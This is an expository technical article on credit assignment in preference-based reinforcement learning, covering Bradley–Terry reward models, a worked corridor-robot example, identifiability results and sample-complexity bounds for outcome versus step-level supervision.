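# Credit Assignment in Trajectory-Level Preferences: Learning Rewards When a Preferred Trajectory Contains Bad Steps

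## What a comparison of two trajectories tells a learner

Preference-based reinforcement learning methods train an artificial agent on people's judgements of its behaviour. A person watches two stretches of behaviour and says which is better, without giving reasons. A program uses many such answers to fit a function that scores behaviour, and the agent then trains to score highly. Engineers use these methods when they can recognise good behaviour but cannot write it down as a formula. Researchers have applied them to simulated robots and video games, and developers use a version of them to train language models.

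A comparison of two trajectories is easy to give but carries little information. Most trajectories mix good steps with bad ones, and the comparison doesn't show which steps led to the preference. Working that out is the problem of credit assignment. When a method gets it wrong, the agent is rewarded for steps that merely occurred in a preferred trajectory, and it learns to repeat them. *Advances in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Abdelkareem, Shehata and Karray, 2024) describes linking a preference to the states and actions behind it as a general challenge for the field.

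### A robot in a corridor

In *PREDILECT*, Holk, Marta and Leite (2024) simulate a Pepper robot that must move between three people to collect a star-shaped goal without passing too close to them. In the paper's opening illustration, a person prefers one of two trajectories and then adds that the robot didn't need to come so near the group. A learner that receives only the preference gets no information about that complaint.

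The robot's *state* at each moment consists of its own position and speed and the positions of the people and the star. The robot takes an *action*, such as a step to the left, and a new state follows. Its *policy* is the rule it uses to choose actions. A *trajectory* is the full sequence of states and actions in one run, and a *segment* is a short stretch of a trajectory. A *reward* is a number attached to a single step, and reinforcement learning adjusts the policy by trial and error so that the robot collects as much reward as possible over time. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2021) describes the standard set-up, in which a designer supplies the reward function in advance.

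Suppose the person's true rewards in the corridor are +5 for reaching the star, −2 for each close pass and 0 for every other step. The robot isn't given these numbers, and the person might struggle to state them, for example to say whether a close pass is worth −2 or −3. But they can easily say which of two runs went better.

*A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Wirth, Akrour and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes comparisons of two actions in the same state, of two states, and of two trajectories. To judge whether the robot should step left or right in a given state, a person has to foresee where each step leads in the long run. Trajectories are arguably the easiest to compare, since the person can see how things turned out. But the algorithm, rather than the person, must then assign credit by determining which states or actions were responsible for the preference.

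### From clips to a reward function

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano et al., 2017) introduced the method that most later work builds on. Three processes run in parallel. First, the policy acts in its environment, and an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts it to raise the reward predicted by a neural network, the *reward model*. Second, software cuts pairs of segments from the resulting trajectories and shows them to a person as short video clips. Third, the reward model trains on all the answers collected so far. The person can choose the clip they prefer, declare a tie or answer "can't tell". A tie counts half towards each clip, and the software discards pairs marked "can't tell".

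The clips lasted between one and two seconds. Clips of the simulated robots were 1.5 seconds long, which is 15 to 60 time steps depending on the task, and clips of Atari games were 25 time steps long.

The reward model gives a number r to each step, and the score of a clip is the sum of its step rewards, with no discount for later steps. This sum is the clip's *partial return*. Write R(A) for the partial return of clip A and R(B) for that of clip B. The predicted probability that the person prefers A is then

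P(A preferred to B) = exp R(A) / (exp R(A) + exp R(B)).

Dividing through by exp R(A) gives a probability of 1 / (1 + exp(−(R(A) − R(B)))), which depends only on the difference between the two scores. Statisticians call this the Bradley–Terry model, after a 1952 paper on ranking from paired comparisons, and chess ratings work in much the same way. If the two clips have equal scores, the probability is 50%. It rises to 73% when A leads by one point and to 95% when A leads by three.

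Training picks the reward model whose predictions best match the answers. For each comparison, let p be the probability that the model gave to the person's choice. The *cross-entropy loss* for that comparison is −log p, and training minimises the total. The loss is about 0.05 for a confident, correct prediction (p = 0.95), 0.69 for an even guess (p = 0.5), and 3.0 for a confident, wrong prediction (p = 0.05).

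Christiano and colleagues made some practical adjustments. They assumed a 10% chance that the person answers at random, because people make mistakes at a steady rate even when the difference between two clips is obvious. They averaged several reward models. They also rescaled the predicted rewards to a mean of zero, since comparisons don't determine the overall level of reward. Adding 7 to the reward for every step, for example, raises the totals of two equally long clips by the same amount.

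The results explain why the method spread. With 700 comparisons per task, the agents nearly matched reinforcement learning with the true reward on all eight simulated robotics tasks. Results were more mixed on seven Atari games, with 5,500 comparisons each. The researchers also taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, a task with no ready-made reward function, using 900 comparisons and less than an hour of human time. So the method works on many tasks despite any problems with learning from preferences alone. *SP3O* (Assmus, Zhang and Ying, 2026) points out that most of the literature still assumes that preferences depend on summed step rewards, whether the items compared are short segments or complete trajectories.

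### Why segments replaced whole trajectories

Earlier researchers had asked people to compare entire trajectories. Christiano and colleagues cut trajectories into clips, which let them gather about a hundred times as many comparisons with less than ten times as much human time. Their contractors took three to five seconds to compare a typical pair.

The clip length was a compromise, because longer clips were more useful per clip but less useful per frame. With very short clips, raters spent most of their time working out what was going on, while above a certain length, rating time grew roughly in proportion to clip length. The researchers tried to choose the shortest length in that range. They also tested single frames on the robotics tasks, but these performed much worse and would have needed many more comparisons to match the clips.

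A choice between two trajectories gives at most one bit of information, however long they are, so Assmus and colleagues reason that comparing many short segments gives more information than comparing a few long ones with the same total footage. They add that a person can hardly compare two drives that each last for hours. However, in their method, which trains the policy from segment comparisons without a reward model, segments that were too short could hurt performance, as could segments that were too long.

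Cutting trajectories into segments also narrows the search for the responsible step. A verdict on 25 steps leaves 25 candidates, while a verdict on a whole game may leave thousands. But the learner still has to work out which steps within a segment mattered, since a second and a half is long enough for a robot to brush past somebody and touch a star. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) therefore overstates the benefit when it describes shorter segments as resolving the credit-assignment problems of whole trajectories, which it offers as a likely cause of noise in its own results.

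Segments cut from different moments usually begin in different states, so a clip may look better only because the robot already stood beside the star when it began. Wirth and colleagues warn that a preference between trajectories with different starting points might reflect either the initial situation or the behaviour. Christiano and colleagues tried to address this by giving their contractors instructions that come close to asking them to add up step rewards. Contractors were to pick the clip in which "better things happen", judge only events they saw, and, in the Atari games, ignore how the agent had got into its situation.

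### The same push on every step

To see how one answer affects the reward model, suppose the person prefers A to B, and let d = R(A) − R(B). The loss is −log p, where p = 1 / (1 + exp(−d)), and its derivative with respect to d is −(1 − p).

Now take any single step in clip A and raise its reward by a small amount. Because R(A) is a plain sum, d rises by that same amount, whichever step it was. Raise the reward of a step in clip B, and d falls by that amount. The chain rule therefore gives

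derivative of the loss with respect to the reward of any step in the preferred segment: −(1 − p)

derivative of the loss with respect to the reward of any step in the rejected segment: +(1 − p).

Training moves against the derivative, so it pushes every step reward in the preferred clip up with strength 1 − p and every step reward in the rejected clip down with the same strength. The push doesn't depend on what happened at a given step, so the step where the robot touched the star is treated the same as the step where it grazed somebody's elbow.

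The size of the push depends on the pair. If the reward model gave the person's choice a probability of 0.95, the push is 0.05, and if it gave that choice 0.05, the push is 0.95. *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments* (2026), which fits a linear reward with this loss, notes that mispredicted pairs contribute the largest gradient. *Bradley-Terry Policy Optimization for Generative Preference Modeling* (2025) derives a similar weighting for language models that write out their reasoning before they judge. The loss therefore gives more weight to informative comparisons, but it has no way to do the same for informative steps.

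Training pushes up the reward of every step in a preferred trajectory, but the Bradley–Terry model assumes only that one sum of rewards probably exceeds another. A reward function that gives +5 to the star and −2 to the close pass is compatible with a preference for a clip that contains both, and the loss does not penalise a negative step reward inside a preferred clip. *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Nayak, Shaik and colleagues, 2026), a paper on robot navigation, notes that comparisons constrain only the ordering of clips and do not determine a unique reward for each step.

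How, then, do different steps ever come to have different rewards? They do so because a reward model does not store a separate number for each step of each clip. It computes the reward from features of the state and action, and the same features turn up in many clips. In the simplest case the reward is a weighted sum of features, and one training step changes the weights by

step size × (1 − p) × (feature totals in the preferred clip − feature totals in the rejected clip).

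(Wirth and colleagues list an older algorithm with the same update but without the factor 1 − p.) Whatever the two clips have in common cancels out. If the robot rolls forward ten times in each, the comparison doesn't change the weight on rolling forward. A feature gains weight when it appears more often in preferred clips than in the clips they beat, so over many comparisons the updates affect some features more than others, even though each update treats every step in a clip equally.

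This can work poorly in practice. *Search-Based Credit Assignment for Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) plots the rewards that a standard reward model assigned within segments of box-close, a simulated robot task, and they are almost flat. The paper's explanation is that the loss only needs the preferred segment to score slightly higher, so most states settle at similar, average rewards. That seems only partly right. The loss keeps pushing the two sums apart, since −log p reaches zero only at an infinite gap, but it doesn't favor putting the gap in one step over another.

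### Two comparisons, worked through

In the corridor example, the reward model has two features, "reached the star" and "passed close to a person", and both weights start at zero. In clip A the robot reaches the star but makes one close pass on the way. In clip B it does neither. The true returns are 5 − 2 = 3 for A and 0 for B, so the person prefers A.

With both weights at zero, the two clips score the same and p is 0.5. The clips differ by one star and one close pass, so with a step size of 1, each weight rises by 1 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. The close pass, which the person dislikes, now has a reward of +0.5, the same as the star.

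In a second comparison, the robot in clip C reaches the star without a close pass, and the person prefers C to A. The reward model currently scores C at 0.5 and A at 1, so it gives this choice a probability of 1 / (1 + exp(0.5)), or about 0.38. The push is therefore 1 − 0.38, or 0.62. Both clips contain the star, so the star cancels and its weight stays at 0.5. The close pass occurs only in the rejected clip, so its weight falls by 0.62, from 0.5 to about −0.12.

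Add a clip D, in which the robot passes close to somebody and never reaches the star, and the scores at each stage look like this:

| Clip | What happens | True return | Score after A beats B | Score after C also beats A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | star, no close pass | 5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| A | star and close pass | 3 | 1.0 | 0.38 |
| B | neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D | close pass, no star | −2 | 0.5 | −0.12 |

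After one comparison, the reward model ranks A above C, the best of the four clips, and scores D, the worst, as highly as C. After two, it ranks all four correctly, even though nobody judged D. The learned rewards are still far from +5 and −2, but a policy trained on them would head for the star and keep its distance.

### When the correcting comparison is missing

Suppose the data compare A with B a million times but never compare C with A. Each update repeats the first with a smaller push, so the two weights rise together for as long as training runs, and more data of the same kind will not separate them.

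The same thing happens if the person's choices are noisy as the Bradley–Terry model assumes. With true returns of 3 and 0, the person picks A about 95% of the time. From that frequency a learner can work out only that the two weights add up to 3. The true pair (5, −2) fits perfectly, but so do (1.5, 1.5) and (0, 3), which gives all the credit to the close pass. Training that starts from zero ends at 1.5 each, because every update changes the two weights equally.

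Regularisation, the usual remedy when data leave several answers open, does not help here. Nayak and colleagues, who also collect people's reasons, penalise the squares of the step rewards and jumps between neighbouring steps. In the corridor, a penalty on squares selects the wrong answer, because the penalty is 1.5² + 1.5² = 4.5 for the even split and 5² + (−2)² = 29 for the true rewards. One more choice frequency would identify the true rewards. If the person picks C over A 88% of the time, the close pass must be worth −2, so the star must be worth 5.

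The condition for learning the right reward is that some comparison includes a trajectory with the bad step but not the good one, or the good step but not the bad one. Comparing C with A would meet this condition, as would comparing B with D. If the only way to the star leads past people, no such pair can exist. The mistake may not show in that corridor, because the reward model still correctly ranks A above B, but it shows when a second route opens. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* describes such learned rewards as relying on features that merely occur alongside preferred behaviour, and failing when the correlation disappears or reverses. Researchers call this *causal confusion*.

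Most real data lie somewhere between constant co-occurrence and none. Suppose there are nine comparisons of A with B for every comparison of C with A, and each training step averages over all ten. Starting from zero with a step size of 1, the weight on the close pass rises for nine steps, to about 0.93. It then begins to fall, because the common comparison is predicted well and contributes less to each update, while the rare one is still predicted badly. With enough training, the weight becomes negative. A rare counterexample can therefore correct the error, but only late in training, so an engineer who stops early may miss the correction.

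One source of variation is the agent itself. A robot with a reward for close passes will start seeking people out, and if raters are still at work, they will see clips like D and prefer the alternatives. When Christiano and colleagues removed this feedback by training the reward model only on comparisons from the beginning of training, it captured part of the true reward, and maximising that part led to bizarre behaviour. In Pong, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and played endless repeating rallies. Their usual method also shows people the pairs on which several reward models' predictions differ most. This ought to help in the corridor, since models that had split the credit differently would make different predictions about C against A. In their tests, however, this way of choosing pairs was crude, and on some tasks it did worse than choosing at random.

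Credit that spills over to neighbouring steps can sometimes help. Simulated robots trained on a reward learned from 1,400 comparisons, generated using the true reward, did slightly better than robots trained on the true reward directly. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the reward model had learned to give positive rewards to whatever usually comes before success, which makes a task easier to learn. In the corridor, a step towards the star has a true reward of 0, but giving it a small positive reward would do no harm and would probably help. A close pass on the way to the star gains reward by the same mechanism. If both always accompany the star, the learner can't tell from the comparisons which is a useful step and which is a flaw.

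### Two problems with one name

Reinforcement learning had a credit-assignment problem long before anyone trained agents on comparisons. Suppose the robot has the true reward function and collects +5 at the star after forty steps. The reward and its timing are known, but not how much each earlier action contributed to it. Algorithms commonly estimate the *advantage* of an action, which Zhang and colleagues define as the gain from taking that action compared with the average action in the same state. The robot can improve these estimates by itself, for example by turning left instead of right and seeing whether it still reaches the star.

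In learning from comparisons, the reward is unknown. More driving in the corridor cannot show whether the person liked the star, the close pass or both. Only more human judgements can, and they are expensive to collect. Wirth and colleagues call this problem comparable to credit assignment in ordinary reinforcement learning, and the two are alike in form because both require spreading one signal over many steps. But the missing information differs, so a method that solves one may not help with the other.

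Wirth and colleagues also point out that any explicit division of a verdict into step rewards assumes the person judges each step separately, based only on its state and action. Someone who minds the second close pass more than the first violates this assumption, unless the robot's state description includes a record of earlier passes.

In a working system, the two problems occur one after the other. The reward model assigns +0.5 to passing close to people. The reinforcement-learning algorithm then correctly attributes that reward to the turn that brought the robot near them, and makes the turn more likely. More accurate attribution in this second step therefore makes the robot crowd people more reliably.

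## Mathematical results on recovering step rewards from whole-trajectory judgements

In the corridor, a million comparisons of clip A with clip B could not separate the star from the close pass, because the data lacked the one comparison that would have distinguished them. A theorist can remove that obstacle by assuming that every possible pair of segments appears in the data arbitrarily often. That leaves the questions of whether such unlimited data would determine the right reward function and how many comparisons a learner needs to get close to it.

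### Partial return and regret

Whether unlimited comparisons are enough to recover the step rewards depends on what the judge is comparing. The Bradley–Terry learner assumes that the judge compares partial return, the sum of the step rewards in each segment. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that the judge compares *regret*, or how far each segment falls short of the best decisions available.

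The definition needs three quantities. V\*(s) is the total reward an agent can expect from state s onwards if it always acts as well as possible. Q\*(s, a) is what it can expect if it takes action a in state s and acts as well as possible after that. The optimal advantage is the difference, A\*(s, a) = Q\*(s, a) − V\*(s). It is zero for a best action and negative for any other. The regret of a segment is the negated sum of its optimal advantages:

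regret = −[A\*(s₀, a₀) + A\*(s₁, a₁) + … + A\*(sₙ₋₁, aₙ₋₁)].

If every action has a certain result, the values of the states in the middle cancel, which leaves

regret = V\*(first state) − (partial return + V\*(last state)).

Suppose an agent gets a reward of −1 per step until it reaches a goal, and it starts five steps away, so that V\* is −5 at the start. In one clip it takes two steps towards the goal, and in another it takes two steps away from it. Both clips have a partial return of −2, so a judge who adds up rewards is indifferent between them. The first clip ends in a state with a value of −3 and has a regret of −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0. The second ends in a state with a value of −7 and has a regret of 4, because the agent wasted two steps and needs two more to undo them.

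In the regret model, the probability of preferring a segment is a logistic function of the difference in regret, with lower regret preferred. This model agrees with the partial-return model if both segments start in the same state, run to the end of the task and involve no chance. The two differ for segments cut from the middle of a trajectory, and for lucky or unlucky results. Knox and colleagues illustrate this with a car speeding towards a wall it has not yet hit, and another that escapes a crash with a scrape. Only the scrape reduces the reward within the segment, so the partial-return model predicts a preference for the car that is about to crash.

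### Where unlimited comparisons fail

Knox and colleagues call a preference model *identifiable* if unlimited comparisons generated by it always determine a reward function with the same best policies as the true one, though the reward values may differ. They prove that the partial-return model is not identifiable.

One of their counterexamples is a lottery. An agent chooses between a safe action worth 0 and a gamble that wins a prize or loses 10, with equal chances. If the prize is 11, the gamble is worth +0.5 on average and the agent should take it. If the prize is 9, the gamble is worth −0.5 and the agent should refuse. A judge who compares partial returns without error prefers winning to playing safe and playing safe to losing, whichever the prize is. The two reward functions therefore produce identical data but have different optimal actions, because the comparisons show only the order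 of the outcomes, while the right choice under risk also depends on how far apart they are.

A judge who sometimes makes mistakes gives more information than one who never does. A Bradley–Terry judge would prefer the safe result to the win about once in 60,000 comparisons if the prize is 11, and about once in 8,100 if it is 9, so a learner could work out the prize from the error rate. But this works only if real mistakes follow the logistic curve. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) prove in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that when mistakes don't follow it, Bradley–Terry training finds the closest fit to the observed choice frequencies, weighting each pair by how often it appears in the data. The fitted rewards then depend partly on which pairs the engineer collected.

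Another counterexample involves no chance. Suppose an agent can stop at once for a reward of −10 or take a two-step detour to the same end. The detour is better than stopping if each step has a reward of −4, for a total of −8, but worse if each has a reward of −6, for a total of −12. A judge who compares one-step segments without error prefers any detour step to stopping in both cases. Longer segments fix this example, but Knox and colleagues show how to build a longer detour that recreates the problem for any fixed segment length.

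The constant-shift problem is more serious in practice, because it arises with noisy judges too. Comparisons of equally long segments can't reveal a constant added to the reward for every step. This constant is harmless if all trajectories have the same length, but it can reverse the goal if the task ends when the agent succeeds. In the corridor, suppose that reaching the star ends the run. Adding 1 to every step makes the star worth 6, but the robot now also earns 1 per step for wandering, and seven steps of that earn more than going straight to the star. With no time limit, the robot would never go to the star.

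Rescaling the rewards to a mean of zero, as Christiano and colleagues did, can also fail. If the true reward is −1 for every step, rescaling makes every reward 0, so the agent has no incentive to finish quickly. Knox and colleagues suspect that this weakness partly explains why researchers often force tasks to a fixed length. In their grid worlds, where episodes could end early, the partial-return model performed catastrophically until they added a stopgap. Comparing segments of unequal length would also help, since a constant added to every step's reward would no longer cancel.

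They also prove that comparisons of single-step segments don't reveal the discount factor, the number by which a reward is multiplied for each step of delay.

### What the regret theorem asks of the judge

If preferences follow regret, unlimited comparisons determine the optimal policies. A segment has zero regret if every action in it is optimal and positive regret otherwise, so the most preferred segments are exactly those without a bad step. Since the data contain every possible segment, the most preferred ones include every optimal action in every state, and any policy that uses only those actions is optimal. A learned reward function that reproduces all the preferences must produce the same most preferred segments, and so the same optimal policies.

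This argument works with or without noise. In the lottery, a regret judge treats the winning and losing tickets as equally good, and ranks both above the safe action if the prize is 11 but not if it is 9. Any constant shift that changes the best actions also changes the ranking by regret, so it no longer goes unnoticed.

However, the theorem makes demanding assumptions about the judge, who must recognise good and bad decisions on sight and prefer a sound decision with a bad result to a poor one with a lucky result. Knox and colleagues concede that people without expertise are less likely to recognise good and bad decisions. They also suspect that people can judge by either the decision or its result, and that training or interface design can influence which they use. The theorem therefore relies on the person for much of the credit assignment, because they have to know which steps were good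 to give the answers it requires. The learner's task is also difficult, because it must work out optimal play under each candidate reward function before it can compute regret.

### Credit assignment as linear regression

Real data is limited, so a practical method also needs a way to choose which trajectories to compare. In *Dueling Posterior Sampling for Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Novoseller, Wei and colleagues (2019) gave what they believe was the first performance guarantee for this kind of learning. They assume finitely many states and actions, and describe each trajectory by a vector x that counts how often it visits each state–action pair. If r is the vector of unknown rewards, the trajectory's total reward is r · x.

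They also assume that the probability of preferring one trajectory rises in a straight line with the difference in totals. Code the answer y as +½ if the person prefers the second trajectory and −½ if they prefer the first. Its expected value is then r · (x₂ − x₁), after a suitable rescaling of r. That is an ordinary linear regression, with visit-count differences as inputs and answers as outputs. The estimate of the rewards is

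r̂ = M⁻¹ × (sum of y × (x₂ − x₁)), where M = λI + sum of (x₂ − x₁)(x₂ − x₁)ᵀ.

Here I is the identity matrix, and λ ≥ 1 keeps the estimate stable when there is little data. In the Bayesian interpretation, M⁻¹ also describes, up to a scale factor, the remaining uncertainty about each combination of rewards.

In n comparisons of A with B in the corridor, the count difference is always one star and one close pass. With λ = 1, the regression estimate splits the credit equally between them, as the neural network did after gradient training. The variance of the sum of the two rewards shrinks as n grows, but the variance of their difference stays the same, so the regression, unlike the network, also shows that the equal split is a guess.

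The algorithm uses that record to decide what to try. In each round it randomly draws two reward functions from those that still fit the data, along with two models of how the environment behaves. It computes the best policy for each reward function and its paired model, runs both policies and asks the person to compare the results. Some of the reward functions drawn will reward the close pass and others will penalize it, so the robot will eventually produce the clips needed to separate the close pass from the star, if the corridor allows them.

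Novoseller and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the policies converge to the best one. Regret, the total reward lost while learning, grows asymptotically like S√(2AT log A), where S is the number of states, A the number of actions and T the number of steps taken. The average loss per step therefore falls towards zero. They also state that the sampled rewards converge to the true ones, but because their trajectories all have the same length, this can hold only up to a constant added to every reward.

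The method was tested with simulated judges on three small tasks. The largest was a hill-climbing car, with its position and speed each divided into ten levels. The method clearly beat an earlier preference-based method and came close to an algorithm that received the true reward at every step. The simulated judges compared summed rewards, as the method assumes, so the tests show that the regression works when this central assumption holds and the problem is small enough to list in a table.

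### Learning from totals

Most modern systems learn *offline*, meaning from a fixed collection of trajectories. In *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) ask how much worse such a learner does if it sees only the total reward of each trajectory (*outcome supervision*) instead of the reward for each step (*process supervision*). Many researchers had assumed that it does much worse, and so had paid for step-by-step labels.

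The method selects, from a set of candidate reward functions, the one whose step rewards sum closest to the recorded totals. It then uses that function to fill in the missing step rewards and runs any standard offline algorithm. The danger is that errors in the step rewards can cancel. In the corridor, rewards of (1.5, 1.5) instead of (5, −2) are wrong by 3.5 in opposite directions, so every run that contains both events still gets the right total. A new policy that reaches the star without the close pass would get the wrong total.

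How bad this can get depends on how well the data cover what the new policy does, which can be measured in two ways. *Trajectory coverage* is how many times more often the new policy produces a given complete trajectory than the old one did. *State–action coverage* is the same ratio for a single action in a single state. Suppose the old policy picks between two actions at random at each of 20 steps, the new policy always picks the first, and the actions don't affect which state comes next. Each state–action pair is then at most twice as common as before, but the new policy's trajectory is 2²⁰ times as common, or about a million.

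The central result of Jia and colleagues, the *change-of-trajectory-measure lemma*, shows that the smaller number is the one that matters. Let f be the error in each step reward and f(τ) its sum over a trajectory τ of H steps. Then, up to logarithmic factors,

average of f(τ)² under the new policy ≤ constant × H³ × C × average of f(τ)² under the old policy,

where C is the worst state–action ratio.

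The proof relies on the *Markov property*, which means that once the current state is known, the future doesn't depend on how the agent got there. For example, suppose many runs pass through a spot just in front of the star, some after a close pass and some not. Errors after that spot can't cancel the earlier errors in both groups. If they cancel in the runs with a close pass, the totals are off by 3.5 in the runs without one, and the regression detects the difference. In general, if the error in the totals is small, the errors accumulated before and after any commonly visited state must each be nearly constant. A new policy that joins pieces of old trajectories at such states therefore can't build up a large error. It may also reach states where the errors do vary, but these are rare in the old data, and the new policy visits them at most C times as often.

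It follows that, if total rewards lie between 0 and 1, the error in estimating any policy's value is at most of the order of

H^(3/2) × √(C × log(number of candidate reward functions / δ) / number of trajectories),

with probability 1 − δ. So outcome supervision costs at most a polynomial factor in H, where a naive analysis gives an exponential one. If the data contain no clean route to the star, however, and the new policy takes one, then C is infinite and so is the bound. The missing comparison from the corridor has come back as a missing state–action pair.

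### When the labels are comparisons

The same argument extends to comparisons, with a Bradley–Terry fit replacing the regression on totals, but the bound gains a factor of V × exp(2V), where V is the largest possible total reward. When two totals are far apart, the judge nearly always picks the better one, so its choices give little information about the size of the gap. The factor is about 7 for V = 1 and about 110,000 for V = 5, and the number of comparisons needed grows with the square of this factor. Jia and colleagues regard an exponential dependence on the reward range as a basic feature of the Bradley–Terry model. If total reward grows with the length of the trajectory, a bound that looks polynomial in H is actually exponential in H.

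*Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback* (2025) supports this reading. Its algorithms receive feedback on each of m segments of a trajectory. When that feedback is binary, the upper and lower bounds on the learner's losses depend on exp(H × r_max / 2m), where r_max is the largest reward for a step. With H = 100 and r_max = 0.1, the exponential is about 148 for a whole trajectory and 2.7 for five segments. Dividing the trajectory hardly helps when the feedback is the sum of rewards in each segment, which suggests that short segments are valuable mainly because binary feedback is so coarse.

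Jia and colleagues also describe a limit of their result for language models. Applications of the theory commonly treat each token as an action and the entire text so far as the state. Texts that differ early on then never reach the same state, so state–action coverage is as bad as trajectory coverage. The exponential improvement applies where different histories lead to the same state, as they often do for robots.

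### Advantages work as step rewards, Q-values may not

Some developers derive step labels from final outcomes. They stop a trajectory after action a in state s, have a policy μ finish it many times, and average the results. This estimates Q^μ(s, a), the expected total reward after taking a in s and then following μ. Subtracting the expected total reward when μ also chooses the action in s gives the advantage, A^μ(s, a).

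Jia and colleagues prove that an agent can use the advantages of any fixed policy μ as its step rewards without changing which policy is best. The expected sum of these advantages over the agent's trajectory equals the agent's true expected reward minus that of μ, and μ's expected reward is the same whatever policy the agent follows.

Q-values offer no such guarantee. In their counterexample, the agent first moves to state b or state c for no reward. In b it can then earn 1 or 0, and in c it can earn 2/3 or 1/2. The best plan is to go to b and earn 1. Let μ be a clumsy policy that goes to b and always takes the worse option at the second step. If the agent itself takes the better option, the totals are:

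| Route | True total | Sum of Q-values | Sum of advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| through b | 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 |
| through c | 2/3 | 1/2 + 2/3 = 7/6 | 1/2 + 1/6 = 2/3 |

An agent trained on Q-values goes to c and loses a third of a point. This happens because Q-values count the reward at c twice, once in the score for moving there and again when the agent collects it.

The advantages rank whole routes correctly, but using them to judge individual steps would mislabel the first one. Moving to c, the wrong choice, has an advantage of 1/2, while moving to b has an advantage of 0 because the clumsy policy would waste the opportunity in b. Only summing the advantages over the whole route corrects this.

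### The exact price of a single total

Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, analyse how many trajectories are needed to learn from outcome supervision. With step rewards between 0 and 1, so that totals range up to H, their algorithm needs on the order of H⁴C/ε² trajectories to get within ε of the best policy. On the same reward scale, the number needed by the method of Jia and colleagues grows as H⁵. Ren and Xie also prove that no algorithm can do better than H⁴/ε² in general. The corresponding lower bound for process supervision is H³/ε², so they conclude that seeing one total instead of H step rewards increases the number of trajectories needed by a factor of H, or roughly a hundred for a 100-step task.

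Their hardest case is a fixed sequence of states with two actions at each step and good coverage. Exploration and the environment pose no difficulty there, so the extra factor comes entirely from combining H rewards into one number. For comparisons, they obtain the same dependence on H and C, multiplied by constants that depend on the preference model over the full range of totals. A logistic curve is almost flat when the totals differ greatly, so these constants can become large as trajectories get longer.

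The favourable result no longer holds when the outcome is not a sum. Suppose a trajectory succeeds only if every step is correct, like a proof that a single error invalidates. Ren and Xie prove that a learner may then need on the order of 2^H trajectories, even with two actions per step, no randomness in the environment and C no greater than 2. Random actions almost never produce a success, and all failures receive the same outcome, regardless of which steps were wrong. For 20 steps, their bound requires more than 260,000 trajectories before the expected shortfall can drop below 1/8.

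Outcome-only feedback can also cause problems for learners that gather their own data. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives an algorithm that learns from outcomes or comparisons under suitable conditions. It also describes a problem of dimension d that existing methods solve in about d²/ε² rounds with step rewards. With outcomes alone, the same style of analysis can fail catastrophically on this problem.

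### How far back an outcome can reach

Emadi (2026), in *The Critical Horizon*, studies factories and chains of reasoning in which only the end result gets a pass or a fail. Suppose a step leaves the work in a good or a bad condition. Later steps blur the distinction, since good work may be spoiled and bad work may be rescued. Let η be the largest share of the statistical difference between the two cases that can survive one further step. After k steps, at most η^k of it is left, so telling the cases apart from end results with total error ε takes at least

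(1 − ε)² / (η^k × Δ²)

outcomes, where Δ² is the size of the original difference (a chi-squared divergence). Turned around, the formula gives a *critical horizon* of about log(nΔ²) / log(1/η) steps for n outcomes. With a million outcomes and Δ² = 0.1, it is about 110 steps if η is 0.9, but only 32 if η is 0.7. Doubling the data at η = 0.9 adds fewer than seven steps.

Finishing the same partial trajectory many times has limited benefit because attempts that share a beginning tend to fail together. If their results have a correlation of 0.2, 500 attempts provide about as much information as five independent ones. For language-model solutions to school mathematics problems, Emadi measured a correlation of about 0.49, and the benefit levelled off at the equivalent of 2.2 independent attempts. Intermediate checks work better because each step's effect has to be traced only as far as the next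 check. But the number of checks must grow almost in proportion to the length of the process to keep the amount of data needed polynomial.

In Emadi's simulations, accuracy in identifying the step at fault fell to chance at or before the predicted horizon. The simulations used artificial chains with a known η, so they confirm the formula but don't show that real reasoning loses information at a steady rate.

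### Which assumptions separate the bounds

Emadi attributes the conflict with Jia and colleagues to coverage, which worsens exponentially with trajectory length in the processes that *The Critical Horizon* describes. Coverage can't fully explain the conflict, because Ren and Xie get an exponential bound with C at most 2. The other factor is whether the outcome is a sum of rewards that depend only on the current state and action.

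The two explanations are compatible, because the definition of the state determines which assumption fails in the all-steps-correct problem. If the state is just the step number, coverage is good, but the outcome is a product, so the additive theorems don't apply. If the state includes the full record of past actions, the outcome is a sum with a single reward at the last step, but coverage is poor because the state "everything correct so far" is exponentially rare in the data.

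The bounds also measure different things. Jia and colleagues and Ren and Xie ask whether the learner ends up with a good policy, while Emadi asks whether it can tell if a particular step was good. Suppose each later step has a 5% chance of flipping good work to bad or bad to good. An early success then raises the chance of a good final result fifty steps later by only about half a percentage point. A learner that misses the early step's contribution therefore loses very little, as long as the later steps stay that unreliable. If training makes them more reliable, the early step starts to matter, and data from the improved policy will also carry a stronger signal about it, though old data may not.

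### From a bound to a trained network

A favourable bound guarantees accurate totals, but not accurate step rewards. Suppose that every recorded run through a certain doorway goes on to reach the star, and that no run reaches the star any other way. Moving the 5 points from the star to the doorway changes no total, so no amount of such data can reveal the error. A robot that later learns to turn back at the doorway will collect its 5 points there and never fetch the star. The reward model is wrong, but the theorem still holds because turning back falls outside its coverage condition.

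The theorems also assume that the set of candidate reward functions contains the true reward and that the learner finds the best-fitting function in that set. Ren and Xie further assume that the learner's set of value functions can represent the result of each planning step under every candidate reward. But a neural network may be unable to represent exactly what the person wants, and training may stop well short of the best fit, as in the corridor, where stopping early left the close pass with a positive reward.

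Pukdee and colleagues find that the amount of data needed also depends on how clear the preferences are and how well the comparisons link the options. If nobody compares trajectories in one group with those in another, the ranking within each group can be sound, but the level of one group relative to the other remains arbitrary.

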